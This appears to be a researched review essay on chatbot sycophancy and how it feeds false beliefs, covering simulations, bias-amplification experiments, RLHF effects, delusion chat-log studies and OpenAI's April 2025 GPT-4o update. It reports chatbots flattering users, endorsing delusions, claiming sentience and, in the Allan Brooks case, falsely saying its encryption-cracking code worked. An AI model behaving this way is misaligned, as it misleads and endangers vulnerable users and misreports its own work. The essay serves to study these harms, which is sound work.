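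Real chatbots could be on either side of that line. Chandra and colleagues took 50% to 70% as a rough guide to real sycophancy rates, based on work by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths cite Fanous and colleagues' finding that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The lower figure seems a better match for inventing support for a false view, and it is just under one in six. Both figures come from tests in which the user objected to an answer to a medical or mathematical question, so neither is a good estimate for a long conversation about a user's own idea.

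### When the chatbot can state only facts

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the simulated chatbot from making anything up, though it could still choose which of its two facts to report. Catastrophic spirals became less common, but even at a sycophancy rate of 10% they were still more frequent than with an impartial chatbot.

The chatbot can mislead a user who holds the false view just by choosing which of two facts to report. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth, so both support it in only 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64%, at least one fact supports the false view, and the chatbot can report that one.

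| What the user has just said | Chance of hearing a fact for the false view if the chatbot chooses at random | Chance if it chooses to please her |
|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines are dangerous" | 40% | 64% |
| "Vaccines are safe" | 40% | 16% |

In 100 rounds, a user who kept voicing the false view would hear about 64 facts for it and 36 against it, a lead of 28 when 12 is enough. If the chatbot chose facts at random, the false view would finish about 20 behind. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than two facts to choose from. With five, it could find support for the false view in 92% of rounds.

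An undecided user is in less danger. She voices each view half the time, so on average 40% of the facts she hears support the false view, the same as with an impartial chatbot. She is at risk if the first facts she hears happen to favor the false view. Three more facts for it than against it are enough to raise her belief in it above about 71%, and she then voices it so often that most of the facts she hears support it.

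By the same arithmetic, a truthful chatbot that always chose to please the user would eventually lead about 15% of simulated users to 99% certainty in a false belief, compared with half for a chatbot that always made things up. A truthful chatbot would also need a much higher sycophancy rate, about 42%, to sustain a false belief that a user already held firmly.

### When the user expects flattery

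The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, without telling her how often. After each reply, she therefore updates her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. If its replies keep supporting whatever she has just said, she gives them less weight.

Warned users had far fewer catastrophic spirals. PPC Land notes that the scale on the chart for these users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users. Sycophancy rates between 10% and 50% still made spirals more common than they were with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, spirals became rarer again because constant agreement is easy to detect.

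But the warning also kept some users from learning that vaccines were safe. Those who correctly concluded that the chatbot was highly sycophantic ignored most of what it told them. They avoided the false belief, but their confidence that vaccines were safe stayed close to 50%.

With both remedies in place, sycophancy still increased the number of spirals at rates of 20% and above. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that made things up did. Chandra and colleagues think that a pattern of selected truths is harder to notice than a pattern of inventions. They compare the warned user to a judge in a well-known economic model, who knows exactly how a prosecutor chooses what evidence to present but still convicts more often because of that selection.

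The remaining risk is small in absolute terms. With 10,000 conversations at each setting, even a difference of a few in a thousand can be statistically significant. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that a tiny share of a billion users would still be many people, but they also describe their settings as arbitrary, if plausible. Their finding that neither remedy works completely is more useful than any estimate of how many real users would be harmed.

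### How much the simplifications matter

Having only two possible answers makes a spiral easier. Any item that counts against one answer counts for the other, and the user can't decide that both are wrong or that the question is badly put. In the number game, people could abandon one wrong rule for another, so confidence in any single wrong rule grows more slowly.

The simulation also treats every item as new, independent and equally strong. A real chatbot may repeat one argument in several forms, and a careful user would count it once. If she heard 12 supporting items but recognised that they contained only five separate arguments, she would reach 88% rather than 99%. But some items deserve much more weight than a factor of 1.5, and one vivid story about an allergic reaction could have as much effect as several ordinary facts.

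The simulated user also never forgets anything, whereas much of the effect in the political persuasion trials faded within months. If a tenth of her accumulated confidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds, faded between rounds, her confidence would level off at about 98% even if every reply agreed with her. If a fifth faded each time, it would level off at about 88%. Very little may fade during a single conversation, so forgetting should matter most for someone who returns to a subject every few weeks.

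The user also has no experience of the world apart from the chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, change this by adding a constant pull towards her ordinary view. In their model, the strength of the feedback loop is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery, so the loop stops if either is zero. In the simplest case, where she has no initial preference for either view, she returns to being undecided if the loop is weaker than the pull. If the loop is stronger, she settles on one of two firm views, one of which is false.

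Because the pull grows rapidly as her view becomes more extreme, she never reaches complete certainty. With the loop at twice its threshold strength, she would settle at about 90%. Strong, genuine evidence can still reverse a false belief in this model, but it reaches her through the chatbot's own searches, so the model does not represent evidence from a friend or a newspaper. Ghosh and colleagues also find that a chatbot that picks out true facts to suit her is harder to counter than one that makes things up, which matches the result for warned users in the earlier simulation. They do not use data from real people to estimate the strength of the loop or the pull, so we cannot tell from their model whether ordinary use is above or below the threshold.

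Other people could also interrupt a spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models users who talk to people with different beliefs as well as to a chatbot, and argues that their beliefs form in a far more complex way than in an exchange between one user and one chatbot. However, friends who shared the false belief could add to the agreement.

Access to outside evidence may help less than it seems, because users don't check every answer equally. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a user who accepts expected answers at face value and looks more closely at surprising ones. A chatbot facing such checks does best to slant its answers towards what the user already believes. Under some conditions, a Bayesian user can do no better than to check this way. If the woman behaved like this, she would question a reply that called the light green but accept one that called it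 red.

Real people may also be harder to mislead than the unwarned user. The ordinary chatbot tested by Conlon and Schwardmann slanted its points towards the user's leaning about as heavily as the simulation's truthful chatbot slants its facts (62% compared with 64%). Yet people moved away from their leaning. The opposing points do not seem to have been more powerful, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that each one was more closely linked to people's choices than a supporting point was. This fits their suggestion that people discount the agreement they expect.

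In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who know how sycophantic a chatbot is can correct for it completely, so only unexpected sycophancy misleads them. The simulated user who received a warning was worse off than those users because she had to estimate the chatbot's sycophancy rate while also using its replies to learn about vaccines.

The default chatbot made people surer of their guesses in the number game, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that their ordinary chatbot made people surer of their original leaning. This may be because agreement was harder to notice in the number game. Someone who reads "that's a sensible choice" can recognise it as agreement and discount it. The numbers 8-10-12 contain no praise and look like independent evidence, so people had little reason to suspect that the chatbot had chosen them to fit the guess.

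## An experiment in which people and an algorithm amplify each other's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed people through 300 rounds with an algorithm trained on other people's slightly biased answers. By comparison, the number game lasted three rounds, and the 100-round conversations involved no real people.

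People saw 12 faces for half a second, with expressions ranging from sad to happy, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Every set of faces was matched with another that was as happy as the first was sad, so "more sad" was the right answer exactly half the time.

### How a small bias grew in training

Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. Most of this bias came in the first block of trials, when the share of "more sad" answers was 56.72%. The share fell to 51.87% after that, so people seem to have been correcting themselves.

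Glickman and Sharot then used all 5,000 answers to train an image classifier, a program that learns to sort pictures from labelled examples. It labelled 65.33% of new sets "more sad". When they trained the same program on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from people's answers.

Training adjusts a classifier to match as many labels as it can, and exaggerating a small bias can help it do so. Suppose the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A classifier that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match 50.2% of the labels (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47), while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on labels like these, it labelled every set "more sad". But when they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched towards "sad", the bias stayed at 3 points, because a small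 bias is useful for prediction only when the labels are noisy.

People's answers were noisy, since they were right only 63% of the time. An invented example with 300 sets of faces shows what a classifier could do with such answers:

| Sets of faces | People who answer "sad" | Classifier's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clearly sad | 75% | "Sad" for all 100 |
| 100 borderline | 53% | "Sad" for all 100 |
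| 100 clearly happy | 31% | "Happy" for all 100 |
| All 300 | 53% | "Sad" for 67% |

The classifier gives the most common answer for each kind of picture, so if a narrow majority of the answers for a borderline set are "sad", it answers "sad" every time. If it could report a 53% chance of "sad" instead of choosing one answer, it would not have to exaggerate that majority.

### How new participants drifted

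Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 32.72% of the time when the classifier's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched.

Glickman and Sharot measured bias in the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer, because someone who switches to "sad" afterwards may just be deferring to it on that picture. Any drift in the first answers had to come from earlier pictures. On average, 56.3% of these answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last.

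People moved most of the way to the classifier's 65.33% but not past it, so the amplification happened in the classifier's training. The bias grew from 3 points in the original group to 11 in the last block of the new group. The experiment measured only one cycle, because nobody trained a second classifier on the new group's answers. If every cycle multiplied the bias like that, it would grow until it reached its maximum.

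It is also unclear whether the faces came to look sadder to people. They may instead have learned to guess "sad" when unsure, which would be sensible if they thought the classifier was good at the task, especially as they could earn a bonus for performing well. Loftus and Palmer had the same problem with their speed estimates and used the question about broken glass to address it, but the face experiment had no equivalent.

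### The same chain with people in place of the classifier

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain without an algorithm. Fifty people looked at 100 sets of faces alongside the original group's answers, then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original group's rate. When another 50 people saw these answers, their bias hardly changed.

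This could be because the human answers were less biased than the classifier's, or because people pay less attention to another person than to an AI. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two more groups of 50 about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers from baseline |
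|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Both explanations were partly right. Believing that the answers came from an AI made people two to three times as likely to change their minds immediately. The slower drift depended on both the answers and the label, and the label's effect emerged over the course of the blocks.

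The supposed source made no difference when Boissin and colleagues tested conversations about conspiracy theories. A likely reason is that those participants read arguments they could assess, whereas the classifier gave a verdict without arguments, so people had only its reputation to judge it by.

### Accurate and biased algorithms

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of 100 dots were moving right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Before seeing a program's answer, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program, so they could not copy its answer.

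The biased program raised people's average overestimate from 0.62 points to 2.66, while the accurate one reduced their average error from 15.03 points to 13.48. In two follow-ups, groups of 50 used only the biased or only the accurate program for five blocks, and both effects grew with practice. People's bias reached an average of about 5 points, a fifth of the program's bias. Repeated use of an algorithm can therefore make people more accurate or more biased, depending on the algorithm.

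Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had equal influence, and conclude that people underestimated the biased program's influence. The comparison is shaky because a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias are different things. One of their two methods also divides the change in bias by people's initial bias, which was close to zero on average. There is better evidence that people didn't notice which way the biased program had shifted their estimates. They rated it as no more influential than the program with random errors, although only the biased program had shifted their estimates to the right.

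### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In each of 100 trials, fifty people saw three of these pictures for a second and a half. Before and after the trials, they chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.36% of the time before and 38.20% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.42% to 27.28%.

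The Stable Diffusion experiment tests only how the images affect people, because nobody trained the model on the participants' choices. Participants also made their second round of choices right after seeing the images, when some may have guessed what the study was about.

### After the algorithm is switched off

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether it continues after the algorithm's help ends. Participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was always wrong about those with 60% dark cells. Participants then sorted 25 samples alone.

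In the last of three experiments, people who had the AI's help and no warning about errors misjudged 35% of the 60%-dark samples while the AI was on and 24% after it was switched off. People who never had its help misjudged 4% and 6% in the same two phases. The task was easy, so people had learned from the AI a mistake they would rarely have made alone. But the whole session took about 13 minutes, so it is only weak evidence about whether the effect would last until the next day.

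### How far this applies to chatbots

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of research on chatbot sycophancy, cites Glickman and Sharot's work as evidence of feedback loops. The experiments show that people can pick up a bias from repeated contact with an AI, but unlike a sycophantic chatbot's answers, the face classifier's didn't depend on what the participant had just chosen. People drifted towards "sad" as it kept contradicting their "happy" answers. A chatbot that agreed with both answers would have given the group no reason to drift in one direction, though it might have made each person surer of their own answer, as in the simulated conversations about vaccines.

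The people who used the classifier were also not the ones who had supplied its training data, whereas the woman who saw the van supplied the error herself. The experiment measured how people judged hundreds of new pictures rather than how they remembered an old one, while she has only one traffic light to remember.

The training step carries over better. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's strong tendency to agree. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores.

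Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 53% of the time. The standard scoring method would then score agreeing answers higher than corrections by the logarithm of 53/47, or about 0.12. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (53/47)^*β*. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 53% of the time with *β* at 1, 65% with *β* at 5 and 77% with *β* at 10.

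The push has little effect on a model that already almost never agrees with the mistake, which is usually the case when the model can produce the right answer. A chatbot has no information of its own about the woman's traffic light, so a preference for agreement can affect its answer more.

Real scoring models favour agreement with the user on only some questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available scoring models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

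### Tests with language models

Researchers have studied parts of the chain with language models, but apparently nobody has repeated all of it. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o showed a larger bias than humans when judging people's competence from their faces. The difference remained when the model used a nine-point scale, so the forced choice between two options does not fully explain it. However, the researchers had told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, which may have increased the bias.

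In another experiment, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI recommendations moved people's choices towards or away from gender stereotypes, depending on which way the recommendations leaned. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, and most did not notice. The assistant influenced them more than similar suggestions shown as static text, so interacting with it seems to have strengthened the effect.

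A complete loop would also need models to learn from the people they had influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis (2025)* looks for signs of this in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and finds that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. It calls this partial support for its hypothesis that such loops entrench false beliefs, although people can discuss a narrower range of ideas without being wrong more often.

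*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found no sign that forecasters were absorbing language models' errors. Before ChatGPT's release, the pattern of forecasters' errors across question types correlated strongly with the models' pattern, at 0.87. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, though the mix of questions may also have changed.

The high early figure suggests that the models had inherited human biases from their training data. The paper argues that the models' main danger is therefore that they confirm mistakes people already make and might otherwise have corrected. Its forecasting data do not test this, but the people who first judged the faces, with no algorithm to confirm their bias, lost most of it after one block.

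## Chat logs of 19 people who showed delusional thinking

In almost all the studies so far, researchers decided how the chatbot would behave or what people would discuss with it. A few people have shared long logs of their own conversations, outside any experiment, in which they came to believe something false. These logs give the closest view of how a chatbot's answers and a user's beliefs and questions influence each other in real use, though they come from extreme cases.

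### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He talked to it for 300 hours over 21 days and became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times analysed the transcript, which contained 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT. Its account appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

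The conversation changed when Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed two-dimensional, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It then called a vague idea of his about time and numbers revolutionary. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote programs to crack standard encryption, and after they made little progress, it falsely claimed that they had worked. Brooks now thought the world's security was at risk, so he sent government agencies messages that ChatGPT had drafted. When almost nobody replied, ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious. It could also draw on earlier chats, so opening a new one did not necessarily remove their influence.

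Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and it put the chance that the theory was true close to zero. Yet when the journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation and had them write the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. The earlier messages seem to have had a large effect on the replies. But the test was informal, and Brooks was already looking for a second opinion when he turned to Gemini, which may have affected how he described the theory.

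Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and he had no history of mental illness. The researchers who study such logs use "delusion" more loosely than a clinician would, to mean an impossible or highly implausible belief, whether or not the person has a psychiatric disorder.

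### The "folie à deux" account

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed a general explanation for cases like this in *Technological folie à deux*. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In the paper's account, a user voices a false belief and the chatbot validates it with apparent confidence, which strengthens the belief. The user then expresses it more firmly, and the chatbot's next reply goes further too, because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. The user's attachment to the chatbot can grow in the same way, leaving less time for people who might disagree.

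Dohnány and colleagues expect the process to affect some people more than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people who are lonely or socially anxious may prefer a chatbot to other people. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other about a worrying event at work. One played a user with a given degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. In 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The result shows that this model's output becomes more paranoid when the text it receives is paranoid, but it reveals little about people, since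 none took part. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name *folie à deux*. In the classic description, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them who is not psychotic. A chatbot cannot be psychotic, so the comparison is more figurative than accurate. The latest diagnostic manuals also no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate disorder. The criticism of the label is fair, but the proposed feedback could still occur, because it only requires each side's messages to influence the other's.

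### What the messages contained

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, made the first detailed study of chatbot conversations with people who showed delusional thinking. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their chat logs. They received other logs through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs came from 19 people and contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Three people account for more than half of the messages.

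Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient, with some overlap. The false belief did not always start with the user. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another grew attached to a character in a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot's help, and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot. A third pasted the same ritual message into many conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality, which is roughly what stored notes do automatically. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

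The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the assistant claims others admire or respect the user", and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash apply them because there were too many messages to label by hand. Gemini scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. To check its judgements, the researchers had three people rate each of 560 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini's agreement with the human majority was 0.566, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.613.

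The codes differ widely, which these averages don't show. For each code, the table shows the average share of chatbot messages that received it and how many of Gemini's positive labels the human majority confirmed in the check.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Labels confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
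| Restated what the user had written | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

Moore and colleagues give two figures for the share of chatbot messages with at least one marker of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. Either is plausible, because affirmation alone accounts for 65% and most of those labels held up when checked. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. Gemini also applied codes too freely overall. Among the randomly chosen messages in the check, it found a match 49 times, while the human majority found one only 25 times.

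Even an accurate figure would not show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the researchers had no comparison group of ordinary users, who also receive plenty of affirmation. They also counted restating the user's words as sycophancy, although a chatbot can do this without agreeing. On average, the chatbots dismissed evidence against a belief outright in only 2.7% of their messages.

Moore and colleagues found that after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience by the chatbot were also associated with longer conversations. But the analysis compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, and the halfway point leaves 100 messages in a conversation of 200 but only 50 in a conversation of 100. The result therefore mostly means that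 romantic messages appear in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues accept that romance may have kept people talking, or that long conversations may have given romance time to develop.

The order of messages gives a better hint of influence. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim to be sentient were 3.9 times as high. This looks like the first step of the loop, in which the user's wording affects the chatbot's answer. But part of the increase must arise because romantic messages are concentrated in certain conversations, while the usual odds are calculated from all conversations.

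### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same set of messages to estimate how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other. It considered only whether each message endorsed a delusion. Users endorsed one in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did in 28.6% of theirs.

In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this push fades by a fixed proportion each turn. There are four paths, because the user and the chatbot can each influence the other and themselves. Each path has a strength and a half-life, which is the number of turns it takes for half of the push to disappear. The model measures pushes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a push of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a delusional message. For the user's next message, the formula is:

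log-odds = *a* + 1.25 × *C* + 1.01 × *U*

Here *a* is how often a typical user endorses a delusion without any push, *C* is what remains of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *U* is what remains of the user's own. Updating *C* or *U* means adding the delusional messages since the last turn, then multiplying the total by the share that survives each turn. The formula for the chatbot's next message has the same form. The table's last two columns follow from the estimates of strength and fading.

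| Path | Strength | Half-life in turns | Share left after each turn | Total push of one message over all later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 22% | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 42% | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 76% | 4.0 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 75% | 3.0 |

The user's influence on the chatbot looks enormous at 5.68, but it never acts at full strength, because the model applies the fading even before the first reply. The influence of a single message on the other side is as follows:

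| Turns later | User's push on the chatbot | Chatbot's push on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A delusional message has far more effect on the next turn than on the third. When a typical user sends one, the chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion rises from about 7% to 21%. When the chatbot sends one, the chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion rises from about 5% to 8%. The chatbot's influence overtakes the user's between the second turn and the third, but both are small by then. Three turns after it is sent, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the odds of one from the user by about 10%, compared with about 6% in the other direction.

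Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. This is correct, but over all later turns, a single user message still influences the chatbot more than a single chatbot message influences the user (1.6 compared with 0.9). In the actual conversations, however, the average influence on users was larger than that on chatbots (0.38 compared with 0.24). The main reason seems to be that the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did.

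The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, with an average push of 1.09. Because this push fades slowly, it builds up when delusional messages follow each other closely. If a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in a long run of replies while the user has endorsed none, the estimated chance that its next reply will endorse one is still 81%. The journalists' test with Brooks's conversation fits this pattern, since two other chatbots continued the story when given the earlier replies.

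In a similar calculation, a user who has endorsed a delusion in every recent message has about a 51% chance of doing so again if the chatbot has endorsed none, and a 72% chance if it has endorsed one every time. That is a substantial difference for someone already deeply involved, though users also sustain their own delusional thinking to a large extent.

These numbers describe what people wrote, which may change faster than what they believe. Someone who stops discussing a cosmic theory to ask for a recipe will briefly appear to have recovered. The model also resets every push to zero at the start of a new conversation, so it leaves out what the user remembers from the day before, and any stored notes, which make up the fourth link of the loop.

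### Whether the users would have become deluded anyway

People have long built delusions around the technology of their day. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 work on patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine", which could include invisible wires connected to the bed. Radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Chatbots might likewise give people new material for delusions they would have developed anyway.

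Some of the evidence fits this view. In 15 of the 19 logs, Gemini marked at least five messages as mentioning the user's own mental health diagnosis. However, only six of ten such labels held up when checked, and users may have diagnosed themselves or had a common condition such as depression. A person who is becoming manic may also sleep less, talk to a chatbot all night and voice stranger ideas each day, whatever the chatbot replies.

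Mehta and colleagues tested a version of this view by comparing the two-way model with a one-way model, in which the user influences the chatbot but its replies don't affect what the user writes next. The two-way model fitted the logs better. The test statistic was 2,988, whereas about 3 would be typical if the chatbot's replies had no such effect, so chance is not a realistic explanation.

With so many messages, though, even a slight improvement gives a huge test statistic. Across the 180,921 user messages, the two-way model assigned a probability about 0.8% higher, on average, to what the user actually did. Most messages contained no delusion and were easy for either model to predict, so the gain was larger than average for some of the others. The comparison is good evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but it is less informative about how much they matter.

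Prediction also doesn't prove causation. Economists call this kind of relationship Granger causality, meaning that one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past allows. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm but doesn't cause it. In a chat log, a user might hint at a belief, the chatbot might spell it out, and the user might then state it openly. If Gemini missed the hint, the model would make it look as if the chatbot had introduced a belief that the user already held.

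Such mistakes are likely. When Mehta and colleagues compared the labels with human judgements, a third of the user messages labelled as delusional had been labelled wrongly, and the labels missed a fifth of the messages that people considered delusional. Gemini also received the three preceding messages with each one it labelled, so a vague reply such as "yes, exactly" could look delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. That would create a link between the chatbot's messages and the user's apparent delusions even if the chatbot had no effect on the user. Labelling the users' messages again without the chatbot's replies would show how much this matters, although some messages would then be hard to interpret.

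Randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or don't endorse their delusions could settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues rightly say this would be unethical. They did not model what happens after a chatbot disagrees or refuses. Brooks's experience with Gemini suggests that disagreement can help, but his doubts had already been growing as experts failed to reply.

The most plausible reading lies between the two views. A user may be vulnerable before the first message, and the chatbot may still make the belief firmer or harder to stop thinking about. Mehta and colleagues suggest something similar. They note that many people have odd beliefs, and that conviction, preoccupation and distress distinguish a clinical delusion better than oddness does, although their labels did not directly measure any of these three.

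The results may also apply to only some users and products. Everyone in the sample had shown signs of delusion and was willing to share their logs, and many had joined a support group because they felt harmed. The sample would not include people who discussed the same ideas with a chatbot and lost interest after an hour. Ten of the 19 users mostly used GPT-4o, one mostly used GPT-5, and the chatbot is unknown for the other eight. The chatbot's strong influence on its own later messages might therefore be partly a feature of GPT-4o, and newer models may change course more easily.

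### How common such cases are

The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% was 560,000 people. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that OpenAI has since said its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly.

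Among 800 million people, some will be experiencing psychosis or mania in any given week, and some of them will use ChatGPT. This figure is therefore not a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed, though it is often taken as one. The estimate could also be too low, because a company's detection system may miss delusions that sound calm and technical, as Brooks's did. Outsiders have little to check it against. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied all of Brooks's chats, according to Fortune (2025), has warned that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

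Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). Moore and colleagues report that the notes of 38 patients suggested harm from a chatbot. That is also about 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because the earlier figure is a share of ChatGPT users, not psychiatric patients. The Danish count depends on whether patients mentioned chatbots and whether staff wrote it down, so it probably understates the number of suspected cases. It also cannot show how many of those patients would have become worse without a chatbot.

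No one has a reliable estimate of how many people develop a delusion because of a chatbot. Morrin et al. (2026) call for a system in which patients can donate their transcripts and researchers can link them to later health outcomes. Such a system would be most useful if it also included similar patients who used chatbots without coming to harm.

Even with better figures on delusions, we would know little about how chatbots affect everyday memory. The woman who saw the van is wrong about the red light, but a red light is entirely plausible, so a search for delusions would never flag her error. Chatbots could cause small errors like hers far more often than delusions, or only rarely. The 19 logs mostly concern theories and the nature of the chatbot, and the codes do not cover whether users misremembered anything. But the logs record exactly what each side wrote, so researchers could compare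 them with what users later claimed they or the chatbot had written, and see whether those recollections shifted towards the delusion.

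## What it would take to interrupt the loop

A remedy can prevent much of the harm without stopping the loop. Suppose the chatbot's answer, the user's memory or belief, and the next question each pass on nine-tenths of any shift. About 73% of the shift then survives each round (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the shifts add up to about 3.7 times the first one. If a remedy cuts one of those fractions to a half, about 40% survives each round and the total falls to about 1.7 times the first shift. The result is the same whichever link the remedy weakens, so it makes sense to start with remedies that take little effort and do no harm when the user is right. Stored notes need separate treatment because they can bring back a mistake the user has already dropped.

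### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented failure at the first link lasted less than a week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

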